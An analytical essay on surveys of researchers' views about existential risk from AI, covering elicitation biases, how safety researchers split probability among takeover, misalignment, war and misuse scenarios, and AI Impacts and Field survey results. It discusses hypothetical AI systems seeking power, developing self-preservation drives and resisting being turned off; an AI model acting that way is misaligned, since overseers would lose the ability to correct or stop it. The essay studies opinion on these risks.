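Students who saw the full diagram gave "all other problems" 7.8%, so only about 6 of the 39 percentage points missing from the first shortened version went to that category. The rest went to causes still on the page, and the battery's share rose from 26% to 43%. In a second experiment, people who saw a shortened diagram also thought starting failures of all kinds were less likely.

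The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average. Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students. That seems a little harsh, because the mechanics moved about 15 of 38 missing points, a much larger fraction than the first group of students did. The comparison is rough, though, since only 13 mechanics saw the full diagram. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* similarly reports that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still did not fully correct for what was missing.

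Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people gave a category more weight when the diagram split it in two. The *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* has three scenarios about misaligned AI and one about misuse. If the same effect applied, splitting misaligned AI into three scenarios would have raised its total share.

The survey's "other scenarios" option plays the same role as "all other problems", so the experiments suggest that respondents gave it too small a share. Its share was high, so they had not simply forgotten unlisted scenarios, but the right share might have been even higher. Nobody can calculate the shortfall as Fischhoff and colleagues did for cars, because there is no full list of AI scenarios to compare with.

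How to correct the problem depends on its cause. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations: the missing causes may not come to mind (availability), people may be unsure which category a cause belongs in (ambiguity), or they may trust that the list's author included everything important (credibility). For availability, surveyors could ask respondents to write down further scenarios before dividing up the probability. Clearer definitions would help with ambiguity. If people trust the list too much, surveyors could explain that they chose the scenarios because they were well known, not because they thought the list was complete.

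### Percentages and odds

The format of the answer can matter far more than the list of options. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which experts and superforecasters (generalists with a strong record on short-range questions) estimated threats to humanity. The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimates were a 5% chance of human extinction by 2100 and a 2% chance of extinction caused by AI. The experts' medians were 6% and 3%, and the superforecasters' were 1% and 0.38%.

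In a follow-up, the institute asked people from the same public sample to give their answers as "1 in X". It first showed them ten examples, such as a 1 in 2 chance that a coin lands tails, a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning over a lifetime, and a 1 in 10 million chance that a newborn becomes president of the United States. The median answer was 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. These are 750,000 and 600,000 times lower than the median answers given as percentages.

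People may have anchored in both cases, meaning their answers drifted towards numbers the question suggested. Percentages suggest numbers between 1 and 99, while the chance of being struck by lightning suggests a much smaller one. The follow-up changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so it cannot show how much each contributed. To find out, the institute could ask for percentages after giving examples of rare events, and for odds after giving only common ones, such as the 1 in 6 chance of rolling a five.

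An older experiment, for which the right answers were known, gives some reason to doubt that the lower figures are more accurate, even though the people who gave them had been shown what small probabilities look like. Fischhoff and MacGregor asked separate groups how deadly various conditions were, and Slovic and colleagues reproduce the results. One group estimated how many of every 100,000 people affected would die. Another estimated how many people survived for each one who died, which is close to asking for "1 in X". The table converts all the answers to deaths per 100,000 people affected.

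| Condition | Asked how many in 100,000 die | Asked how many survive per death | Actual figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza | 393 | 26 | 1 |
| Diabetes | 487 | 52 | 800 |
| Car accidents | 6,195 | 31 | 2,500 |
| Cancer | 10,889 | 160 | 37,500 |

Asking about survivors per death (the odds format) produced lower estimates for all 13 conditions in the experiment. These estimates were closer to the truth for influenza, which kills very few of the people who catch it, but more than 200 times too low for cancer. If the same holds for AI, the odds format would give better answers for a tiny risk and much worse ones for a risk of several per cent. The size of the risk is what the survey is meant to measure, so this result does not help to choose between the formats.

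The follow-up tested only members of the public. One of the institute's employees, speaking personally, expected a smaller effect among experts, who already had views on the subject, and among superforecasters, who are used to working with probabilities. But a smaller effect could still be very large. If changing the format lowered the experts' 3% estimate for AI extinction by a factor of 1,000, the new estimate would be about 1 in 33,000. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, said in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains", and that the tournament's figures might be too high or too low.

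This uncertainty affects the absolute size of people's estimates more than comparisons between people who answered in the same format. It also means researchers should not compare an overall probability collected as a percentage with scenario probabilities collected as odds, because the format alone could make the two differ by a factor of thousands.

### Predicting a panel's vote

In November 2025, critics raised a different problem with the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly asks experts for forecasts about AI. One question described slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. In the rapid scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops new cures for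 cancer. The institute reported that the average expert gave rapid progress a 23% chance and slow progress a 28% chance.

The panel had no option for progress slower than the slow scenario, which one critic already considered very ambitious. Panelists were asked which scenario would best match reality, so the 28% for the slow scenario also had to cover futures in which AI barely improved. The institute's summary left out the words "best matching", so a reader could easily have taken 28% as the chance that AI would reach the abilities in the slow scenario and stop about there. The critic also worried that calling this scenario "slow" would influence what people expected.

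A more basic objection was that the question asked what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, not how probable each scenario was. Suppose one expert is sure that progress will be ambiguous and that 30% of the panel will call it rapid. Another thinks there is a 30% chance of progress so rapid that everyone on the panel will agree, and a 70% chance that nobody will call it rapid. The institute scored answers by their squared error, so each expert's best answer is the average percentage they expect, which is 30% for both. Only the second expert's answer resembles a probability of rapid progress. If the scoring had used absolute error, that expert's best answer would have been zero. At least one respondent later said he had misread the question, so it is not clear what the reported averages measure.

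The institute's researchers accepted some of these points but defended the design. They said the panel could understand "best matching", and that people disagreed so much about current AI that some respondents thought the slow scenario had already been achieved. Adding more scenarios would have made a long survey longer. They had asked about the panel's future vote because they can check it in 2030 and reward accurate forecasters, whereas people may still disagree then about which scenario came true. They added that this was one of 18 questions and that their main findings did not depend on it. The institute first agreed to restore the words "best matching", and by early December had rewritten the result to say that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

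One critic suggested asking for both each expert's own probability for each scenario and a forecast of how the panel will vote. The forecast can be scored, and the probability records what the expert believes. Asking for both would make the survey longer, but it would stop a prediction about other people's opinions from being reported as the probability of a scenario.

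## How safety and governance researchers divide probability among scenarios

In August 2020, Alexis Carlier, Sam Clarke and Jonas Schuett asked people who work on AI risk to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and divide the probability among the possible causes. They published the results in June 2021 as *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, which is probably still the most direct evidence of how such researchers compare the likelihood of different scenarios.

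The questionnaire went to 135 researchers, some independent and the rest at a dozen or more organisations, including MIRI, AI Impacts, Open Philanthropy and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Of the 135, 75 (56%) answered. The options were "Superintelligence", the two scenarios from *What failure looks like*, war, misuse, and "other scenarios". Respondents were supposed to skip any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour, so the figures for different scenarios may come from slightly different groups.

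The designers wanted to know which scenarios experts found most likely, and which deserved more analysis.

### No clear favourite

Respondents as a group gave similar probabilities to the five named scenarios. The median was between 10% and 12.5% for each of them, and 20% for "other scenarios". The means were higher, at 15% to 18% for the named scenarios and 25% for "other scenarios", because some respondents gave very large shares to the scenarios they thought most likely.

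These medians add up to between 70% and 82.5%, not 100%. The medians for the three scenarios about misaligned AI add up to at most 37.5%, but when the designers added up each person's answers for those three, the median total was 50%. Both figures can be right because the median of people's totals need not equal the sum of the medians for each scenario.

The 50% figure is more useful for understanding what researchers were worried about. It means at least half of them gave the best-known scenarios about misaligned AI no more than an even chance of being the cause. The true share for misalignment was probably somewhat higher, because at least a few of the descriptions that respondents gave under "other scenarios" were variations on the three named ones. Most of the other descriptions had no public write-up.

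In *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, Scott Alexander found the even split surprising. He had expected war and misuse to rank above "Superintelligence", because people could destroy themselves with AI before anyone built a system capable of taking over. He also noticed that respondents were slightly more concerned about the risks closest to their own work. People in government and policy worried more about war and misuse, while people in technical fields worried more about AI systems that optimise for the wrong thing. Reading roughly from the graphs, he put the difference at about 10% versus 15%. This difference is large compared with the medians, but it doesn't explain most of the disagreement.

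### How much the researchers disagreed

Although the average probabilities were similar across scenarios, individual respondents did not consider the scenarios about equally likely. Of the respondents, 96% gave at least one scenario a probability of 10% or less, 89% gave at least two scenarios 10% or less, and 64% gave at least three 10% or less. About half (51%) gave at least two scenarios 5% or less.

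Low answers like these show that individual respondents thought some scenarios less likely than others, but the percentages would look just as striking if everyone had dismissed the same three. Respondents must have dismissed different scenarios, because no scenario had a median below 10%. Each scenario also had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more. Nobody can give 70% to two scenarios at once, so these were at least five different people among the 75.

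Answers differed from the mean by an average of 9 to 18 percentage points, depending on the option, and the interquartile range was between 15 and 31 points. For "Superintelligence", the average difference was 13 points, and the middle half of the answers ran from 5% to 20%.

These deviations are between a third and two thirds of the 28 points that would result from six equal camps, each certain of a different option. Few real groups would come close to being that polarised, so the deviations are less moderate than they may sound.

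A less extreme comparison is a group whose members divide 100% among six options at random, with every division equally likely. The expected deviation for such a group is about 11 points.

| Group | Median for one option | Middle half of answers | Mean absolute deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey respondents, on "Superintelligence" | 10% to 12.5% | 5% to 20% | 13 points |
| People who divide 100% at random | 13% | 6% to 24% | 11 points |
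| Six equal camps, each certain of one option | 0% | 0% to 0% | 28 points |
| People who all give the six options equal shares | 16.7% | 16.7% to 16.7% | 0 points |

The respondents disagreed about the "Superintelligence" scenario roughly as much as people answering at random would. Careful people who had reached very different conclusions could produce the same spread, so this doesn't mean the respondents were guessing. But knowing only that someone worked on AI risk in 2020 would have been very little help in predicting which scenario they favoured.

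The respondents also had little confidence in their own answers. They rated it from 0, for answers chosen at random, to 6, for the kind of certainty people have about the odds of a fair die, and the median rating was 2. This is a separate finding from their disagreement, because people can disagree while each being quite sure. Here, most respondents disagreed with their colleagues and suspected that their own views might change with further thought.

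When a reader asked whether respondents who gave a high share to one misalignment scenario tended to give high shares to the others, Clarke replied that there were only weak correlations between some of the scenarios. That tendency would be expected if respondents fell into two camps, one worried about misaligned AI and the other about what people will do with AI. Some weak negative correlation is unavoidable, because a person who gives more to one option has less to give to the rest. With six options that vary equally, the average correlation between two of them is −0.2 even if there are no camps. Clarke added that the correlations might have been stronger without the rule about skipping unfamiliar scenarios.

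Carlier and colleagues concluded that researchers should analyse the existing scenarios in more depth and look for new ones. They acknowledged the objection that more analysis might not help, because people had already tried to settle these questions and still disagreed. They replied that very little of this work had been done, and that most of it concerned "Superintelligence", although respondents did not think that scenario any likelier than the others.

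### The decline of "Superintelligence"

Researchers had previously been less evenly divided. In the survey, 69% reported that they had lowered their estimate for "Superintelligence" since their first year in the field. This fits the change that Adamczewski and Ngo had noticed in the published arguments, but the survey also included many researchers who had never written about their reasons.

The designers pointed out that researchers might have raised their estimates for other scenarios happening first without finding the premises of "Superintelligence" any less plausible. They warned against concluding that most researchers had stopped believing in a sudden leap by a single system. Almost all of the alternatives had become prominent only in the previous four years or so, and a conditional probability has to fall when some of the total goes to new scenarios.

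A hypothetical researcher entered the field with a 10% overall probability of AI catastrophe, of which "Superintelligence" accounted for 8 points and everything else for 2. The scenario's probability conditional on catastrophe was therefore 80%, and by 2020 it had fallen to 40%. The researcher may have learned about several new dangers, which raised "everything else" from 2 points to 12 and doubled the overall probability to 20%, while "Superintelligence" stayed at 8 points. Or they may have come to doubt the sudden leap, which lowered "Superintelligence" from 8 points to about 1.3 and the overall probability to 3.3%. The researcher would report the same decline whether they had become much more worried about AI or much less.

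The published results don't show which history was more common. They also depend on memory, since respondents had to compare their current estimate with one from years earlier that many had probably never written down. The survey's designers later thought it was probably a mistake to name the scenario after Bostrom's book. Respondents who had come to think less of the book as a whole might have rated the scenario less likely because of its name, even though the questionnaire described exactly what it meant.

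The decline may not have lasted. In later interviews with 17 AI safety experts, four considered a very fast transition to powerful AI likely and one considered it unlikely. Both experts who discussed whether one AI system or many would end up in control thought one was more likely. A very fast transition and control by a single system are the two main elements of "Superintelligence", though a handful of interviews cannot establish a trend.

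### A survey of the total

In May 2021, between the first survey and its publication, Rob Bensinger of MIRI ran a much shorter one about the overall level of risk. He had been arguing on the Effective Altruism Forum against an analysis that gave a low probability to a class of AI scenarios, and he wanted to check his impression that most researchers disagreed with it. He sent two questions to about 117 people at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, as well as some who had recently left OpenAI. Forty-four (about 38%) answered, and none gave DeepMind as their affiliation.

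In both questions, Bensinger asked how likely it was that the overall value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been". In the first, the cause was too little technical research on AI safety. He asked people to compare the real future with one in which ten thousand excellent researchers had the equivalent of 200 years to work on safety before AGI arrived. In the second, the cause was AI systems not doing what the people deploying them wanted or intended. He asked both because someone might think AI would go wrong even after an enormous research effort.

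The median answers were 20% to the first question and 30% to the second, and the means were about 30% and 40%. Individual answers varied widely, with one person giving 1.9% and 2% and another giving 98% and 96%.

Some of this variation came from the questions. One respondent answered 50% to the second question but said its wording might cover futures in which nobody ever built AI advanced enough to do what people want. On a narrower reading, their answer would be about 15%. Another answered 56% but would have answered 38% if the question was meant literally, because the people deploying AI might have bad intentions and the future might be better if the systems ignored them. Respondents who agreed that the danger was high also differed in how they answered the two questions. One gave only 20% to the first and 90% to the second, because they thought technical research was necessary but nowhere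 near enough.

Bensinger had predicted several years earlier that at least 80% of safety researchers at five of the organisations would give a probability above 10% in answer to something close to the first question. In the survey, 11 of the 19 people he counted (58%) did so. Among technical researchers, 10 of 15 did. Bensinger himself reported that his prediction was wrong, and he thought opinion had partly shifted since he made it.

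Other people's guesses, by contrast, were mostly too low. Readers of *Predict responses to the “existential risk from AI” survey* could record forecasts before the results came out, and five of the six forecasts for the median answer to the first question were below the actual 20%. Clarke, who had helped run the other survey, forecast 5% for both questions. Evidently, people who knew the field well could be quite wrong about what their colleagues thought, which is a reason to ask those colleagues directly.

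### Two surveys, two totals

The 2020 questionnaire also asked for the overall probability of an AI catastrophe, but the published summary omits the answers. According to Alexander, the median was about 10%, and individual estimates ranged from 0.1% to 100%. The median was 5% for the next 50 years, and 25% for a world in which longtermists, effective altruists and rationalists did no further work on AI safety or governance.

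The estimate of about 10% covers every existential catastrophe due to AI, including wars, deliberate misuse, and futures in which people survive but lose most of what they could have achieved. Alexander read it more narrowly, to mean that even people in the field gave only about a 10% chance to unaligned AI causing human extinction. But someone who gave 10% overall, and half of that to the three misalignment scenarios, would put those scenarios at 5%, and their figure for extinction would be lower still.

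This makes Bensinger's results puzzling. His second question covered only part of what the 2020 question did, namely AI systems that fail to do what their operators intend. A part cannot be more probable than the whole, but the median probability for this part was three times the median for the whole.

| | 2020 survey | 2021 survey, second question |
|---|---|---|
| Cause of the catastrophe | Any bad development, use or governance of AI | AI not doing what its deployers intended |
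| Number of responses | 75 | 44 |
| Median | 10% | 30% |
| Mean | 23% | 40% |
| Respondents at MIRI, out of those who gave an affiliation | 1 of 43 | 5 of 27 |

The difference is partly due to who answered. MIRI's researchers are unusually pessimistic, and their mean answer to the second question in Bensinger's survey was 80%. Without them and the people who gave no affiliation, the mean was about 28%, a little above the 23% in the earlier survey. But the median was still 26%, compared with 10% in the earlier survey. A few very worried people can therefore account for much of the gap between the means, but not the gap between the medians.

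The answer format may also have affected the estimates. Bensinger let people write any number, while the 2020 survey used a menu that started at 0.0001% and had fourteen choices below 10% but only two above 90%. This may have made low answers seem normal. Clarke thought some people might have read "existential catastrophe" as extinction despite the definition, and that a future "drastically less" valuable than it could have been sounds more likely.

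Social pressure could have pushed estimates up or down. Bensinger was known for thinking the risk was high, and some of his respondents had been following the argument that led to the survey. One person who took the 2020 survey recalled feeling odd about giving 65% to things he expected reputable colleagues to put at 10%. He gave his real figure anyway, but others may not have. Nobody has tested these explanations separately, so a figure of 10% or 30% for "what AI safety researchers think" depends heavily on which survey it comes from.

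### Connecting the total to the split

The published results of Carlier and colleagues' 2020 survey show how researchers divided the risk among scenarios, and Bensinger's survey shows how large they thought the risk was. Neither shows whether people who are very worried about AI favour particular scenarios. Bensinger did not ask about scenarios, and his anonymous respondents cannot be matched with those in the earlier survey. Carlier and colleagues collected both kinds of answer from the same people, but they published a shortened version of their results, which does not compare the two, and offered the full version only on request.

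The missing comparison could matter a lot. In a hypothetical group, half the members might put the overall probability of a catastrophe at 50% and the other half at 2%. The more worried half might think there is a 40% chance that "Superintelligence" would be the cause if one occurred, while the others put that chance at 5%. The unconditional probability of the scenario would then be 20% for the worried half and 0.1% for the others, with an average of about 10%.

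If the worried half instead gave "Superintelligence" a conditional probability of 5% and the others gave it 40%, the unconditional probabilities would be 2.5% and 0.8%, which average less than 2%. A surveyor who published only averages would report an overall probability of 26% and a conditional probability of 22.5% for both this group and the original one, even though the original group considers the scenario about six times as likely on average.

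MIRI's staff gave very high totals, and their organisation did much to make "Superintelligence" famous. However, only one respondent to the 2020 survey gave MIRI as an affiliation, which is too few to show how people with high totals divide them among scenarios.

One summary written at the time treated the disagreement over scenarios as another reason not to take Bensinger's results too seriously. This would be fair if researchers estimated the total risk by adding up the probabilities of individual scenarios, because unstable estimates for the scenarios would make the total unstable too. It is less convincing if they start from a general reason, such as the difficulty of controlling something far more capable than its makers, and consider specific scenarios afterwards. The surveys did not ask respondents how they arrived at their estimates.

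### Reading the results today

Everyone in both samples worked on the risks of AI or had done so recently. People who are unconvinced by those risks rarely choose such a career, so the results cannot show how common general concern about AI is. They are more informative about how probability is divided among scenarios, because the respondents were the people most likely to have thought about it. However, 60 of the 135 people approached for the 2020 survey did not answer, and they may have had different views or been less willing to assign percentages to scenarios.

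The scenario definitions also overlapped, and one respondent remembered being unsure whether to count disasters that a well-behaved AI could have prevented. Carlier and colleagues wrote that they would do many things differently if they ran the survey again, and recommended treating it as one piece of evidence among many.

In 2023, the reader who tried to work out research priorities from the results calculated that work on cooperation would be only about half as important as work on the hardest alignment problems. Besides the overlap, Clarke pointed to the respondents' low confidence and objected that a field of research doesn't correspond to a single scenario. Better cooperation between countries, for example, would probably make both war and catastrophic misalignment less likely. He thought comparing specific plans would be more useful. The reader replied that uncertain estimates are still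 better than none, which is reasonable if nobody treats a difference of a few points between two scenarios as meaningful.

Both surveys are best read as a record of opinion at the start of the decade. The first took place more than two years before ChatGPT was released, when respondents had to imagine most of the systems that now exist. Neither survey appears to have been repeated. The nearest successor to Bensinger's is Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, from October and November 2022. The think tank contacted 229 people who knew about AI governance and received 107 responses. It asked for their estimates of the risk of existential catastrophe from AI, their overall plans for managing powerful AI, and their views on funding 53 possible goals. Readers have to request access to the summary of results. A member of the team later regretted that the survey came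 just before ChatGPT changed the political landscape.

A survey of people attending a 2026 summit on existential risk repeated the question about total probability and included one about where the field should direct its resources, but it had no question about how to divide the probability among causes. Someone would have to run the 2020 survey again to find out how today's researchers would split the risk among a sudden takeover, a gradual loss of control, war and misuse. Publishing each person's total and split together, without names, could show whether the most worried researchers are worried about the same thing.

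## What machine-learning researchers accept in general and in particular

Most AI researchers do not work on catastrophic risk, so surveys of them avoid one weakness of the 2020 and 2021 surveys, whose respondents had nearly all chosen to work on the subject. More than half of these researchers still think AI has at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, though many doubt particular steps in the argument or worry more about other harms.

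### One catastrophe, three wordings

In October 2023, AI Impacts emailed about 18,500 people who had published in at least one of six leading AI conferences and journals in 2022. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that 2,778 of them (15%) responded. To avoid attracting mainly people with strong views on risk, AI Impacts described the subject only as the future of AI progress and paid respondents $50.

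Each respondent answered one of three questions, assigned at random, about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The questions differed in the cause they named and in whether they set a time limit.

| Cause and time limit | Responses | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
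| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The first question is close to the wider claim about AI catastrophe, and the second to the claim about misaligned AI. Losing control of AI systems is only one way that AI advances could cause a catastrophe, so the second probability should not be higher than the first, but its median was twice as high. The gap between the two means is about 2.7 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The 2022 edition of the survey had the same pattern. Naming a cause probably made the catastrophe easier to imagine, as it did for the forecasters in Istanbul.

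Nearly all respondents also answered a fourth question, which asked them to suppose that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The median for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was again 5%, but the mean was only 9%. Extinction and permanent disempowerment would presumably both count as extremely bad, and supposing that such powerful AI exists should raise the risk, so one would expect a mean of at least 16.2%. Respondents may have given the worst outcome less because they had to divide the 100% among four other outcomes too. Although 68% of respondents considered good outcomes more likely than bad ones, 48% of these optimists still gave the worst outcome at least a 5% chance.

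The median for extremely bad outcomes was 5% in both 2016 and 2022, and in 2023 it was also 5% among respondents who had thought little about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. The figure therefore cannot be the result of people with a special interest in AI risk answering in large numbers. It is less clear what respondents had in mind. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey, Katja Grace acknowledges that some wrote about risks other than extinction. None of the questions asked how the catastrophe would happen, which critics of such surveys object to.

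### Misinformation ahead of misaligned AI

AI Impacts asked 1,345 of the respondents whether each of eleven scenarios deserved no, a little, substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years. The five scenarios most often rated as deserving substantial or extreme concern were about misinformation, misuse and inequality.

| Scenario | Substantial or extreme concern |
|---|---|
| AI makes it easy to spread false information, such as deepfakes | 86% |
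| AI systems manipulate large-scale trends in public opinion | 79% |
| AI lets dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 73% |
| Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their populations | 73% |
| AI worsens inequality by benefiting some people disproportionately | 71% |

Two of the eleven scenarios were about misaligned AI. In one, a powerful system with badly set goals causes a catastrophe, for example by developing and using weapons. In the other, misaligned systems gain great power and people end up with less say in decisions. In the October 2025 journal version of the paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues rank the scenarios by the share of respondents who chose "extreme concern", and these two come seventh and tenth. More than 30% of respondents thought each deserved at least substantial concern. A majority thought this of only six of the eleven scenarios, and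 five of those are in the table, so at most one of the misaligned AI scenarios can be the sixth.

The ranking looks very different from the results of the 2020 survey, in which people who worked on AI risk gave similar probabilities to misuse and to each of the three misalignment scenarios. But the 2020 survey asked which scenario would have caused an existential catastrophe, while AI Impacts asked about concern, which can reflect how likely a scenario is, how bad it would be, or both. Grace and colleagues say their results cannot separate likelihood from severity.

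Suppose a respondent thinks AI is almost certain to do moderate damage by spreading false information, and has a 5% chance of being misaligned and killing everyone. They might choose "extreme concern" for misinformation and "a little concern" for misaligned AI because the first is so much more likely. Another respondent with the same beliefs might reverse the two ratings because extinction is so much worse. The low ranking of misaligned AI is therefore compatible with the answers about extinction.

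The thirty-year limit may also have lowered concern. As a group, the respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to outperform people at every task by 2047, so many of them must have thought that misaligned AI would become dangerous only near the end of the period or after it. The second misalignment scenario is also mildly worded. A reduced role for humans in decisions could mean the gradual loss of control that Christiano describes, or only that AI approves most mortgage applications.

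### Accepting an argument but doubting a step

Other survey questions covered the reasoning behind the concern. One set summarised an argument by Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook. He argues that the objective people give an AI system may not match human values, which are very hard to specify. He also argues that a sufficiently capable system will try to stay in operation and acquire resources, because both help with almost any task.

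AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) found that 54% of the 1,322 people who answered thought the argument pointed to a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. Another 32% called it moderately important. Most (57%) thought the problem was harder than other problems in AI, but only 31% thought it was more valuable to work on at the time.

AI Impacts asked a different random group of about 650 people which traits at least some of the most advanced AI systems would have in 2043. Of these, 82% thought such systems were likely or very likely to find unexpected ways to achieve their goals. But taking actions to gain power was the only one of the eleven traits whose median answer was below an even chance.

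This combination is awkward because Russell's argument includes the claim that capable systems will acquire resources. Some people may have thought the argument important without accepting all of it, or considered power-seeking unlikely but dangerous enough to matter. Someone who sees a 20% chance that AI systems will seek power thinks it unlikely, but can still consistently see a 5% or 10% chance of catastrophe.

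Respondents were also doubtful about the sudden leap in the "Superintelligence" scenario. Their median estimate was a 10% chance that AI would become vastly better than people at every profession within two years of being able to outperform them at every task, and a 60% chance within thirty years. They were more divided on the general argument for an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems that do nearly all research speed up technological progress more than tenfold in under five years. Of 299 people, 29% thought it was probably correct, 24% gave it about an even chance, and 47% thought it was probably wrong.

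In another group of 671 researchers, 55% thought that people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research. Yet 70% of those who answered a question about safety research wanted society to give it higher priority. Grace and colleagues suggest that the 55% may have been thinking of misunderstandings among the general public.

These results describe opinion in 2023. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, and Grace wrote in October 2025 that the results were coming soon, but the group does not appear to have published them. The 2025 journal article uses the 2022 and 2023 data.

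Opinion may have changed a good deal since then. Kestin and Soares (2026) note in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* that AI became good enough to win the International Mathematical Olympiad more than a decade earlier than forecasters had predicted. A more recent survey of AI forecasts, described in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, is not a good substitute because its participants were a different kind of group. Three-quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance to extremely bad outcomes, whereas only 38% of AI Impacts' respondents gave 10% or more. Epoch AI compares the participants in the more recent survey to junior AI professionals whose views are fairly common in the AI safety community.

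### Nine statements about AI

AI Impacts gave different questions to different people, which makes it hard to see how an individual's beliefs fit together. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a much smaller survey in which the same people rated nine statements. Field took the statements from objections and arguments that AI researchers had raised in earlier interviews. He emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, and 111 (about 10%) responded.

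The table shows the share of respondents who agreed with each statement and the average rating in each group, on a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement). AGI here means AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists.

| Statement | Agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
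| Some AIs, now or in the future, may have welfare we should care about | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
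| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

The abstract gives 78% for the first statement, but the detailed results give 77%. Since 43% called the risks overstated, at least 20% of respondents must have agreed with both statements, assuming everyone rated both. The two beliefs are compatible. Someone who hears prominent people put the chance of catastrophe at 50%, but thinks it is 3%, could reasonably say both that the risk is overstated and that researchers should worry about it.

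The three groups gave fairly similar answers about self-preservation, with safety researchers averaging less than 0.4 points above academics and people in industry. Safety researchers agreed less that people can always turn AIs off, averaging 1.4 to 1.6 points below the other groups. They were also much more likely to think that current methods could lead to AGI, and less likely to think that AGI was too far away to worry about. Many of the academics and people in industry apparently accept that AI systems may resist being shut down, but are less sure that the resistance would succeed or that anyone needs to worry about it yet.

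These comparisons are fragile because so few safety researchers took part. Field gives their share as 9%, or about ten of 111 people, and most came from a fellowship programme he was also taking part in. Probably even fewer rated the statements, since each of their nine averages is a value that seven people's answers could produce. In a group of seven, one person changing an answer from 1 to 5 would raise the average by almost 0.6 points.

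### Tools and agents

Field concluded that the answers form two clusters, which he calls "AI as a controllable tool" and "AI as an uncontrollable agent". People who thought future AIs would be tools without goals also tended to think that the risks were overstated and that people could always turn the systems off. They preferred to build AGI sooner and knew less about safety research. In the other cluster, people who believed that self-preservation drives will emerge also tended to believe that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

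If this is right, some disagreements about scenarios come from a more basic disagreement about what AI is. A person who sees AI as a tool has reason to reject both "Superintelligence" and Christiano's influence-seeking scenario, however their details are revised. The same person could still worry about war and misuse, which require only people with bad intentions or poor judgement. That would fit the AI Impacts results, in which concern about dangerous groups and authoritarian rulers was widespread.

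But Field's clusters are groups of statements, so they don't show that researchers divide into two camps. He linked two statements if their correlation was at least 0.25, positive or negative, which means that one answer might account for only about 6% of the variation in the other. Some respondents also accepted a statement from each cluster. At least 20% agreed both that researchers should be concerned and that the risks are overstated, and at least 12% agreed both that researchers should be concerned and that people can always turn AIs off.

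The split was clearer when Field compared people by when they wanted AGI. Those who wanted it soon gave an average rating of 3.4 to the claim that people can always turn AIs off, while those who never wanted AGI built gave it 1.8. People who believe AIs can always be turned off may see less reason to wait, or wanting AGI may make people more willing to believe this.

### Does unfamiliarity explain scepticism?

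Field suggests that some researchers are sceptical more because they don't know the arguments than because they have considered and rejected them. His main example is "instrumental convergence", the idea that intelligent agents with very different goals will pursue some of the same subgoals, such as self-preservation. Of the respondents, 63% had at most heard of the term, about 16% knew a little about it, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. The abstract misreports this last figure as the share who had heard of it.

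Respondents who knew the term better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. In a sample of this size, the true correlation could be anywhere from almost zero to about −0.4. Some other differences look larger. Among people familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than humans), 15% thought we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest.

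The few safety researchers in the sample could account for much of the correlation. They almost certainly knew "instrumental convergence" well, and they strongly rejected the statement that risks are overstated. If their familiarity was two points higher than everyone else's on the five-point scale, the combined sample would have a correlation of roughly −0.15 even if there was no relationship among the other respondents. These researchers had joined a safety fellowship, so at least some of them probably studied the concepts because they were already worried.

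AI Impacts found a similar pattern in its larger sample, and the result is hard to interpret for the same reason. The median probability of extinction or severe disempowerment was 9% among people who had thought a lot about the subject and 5% among those who had thought little. Grace and colleagues point out that thinking about a topic presumably improves predictions, but that people may also think about AI risk because it worries them.

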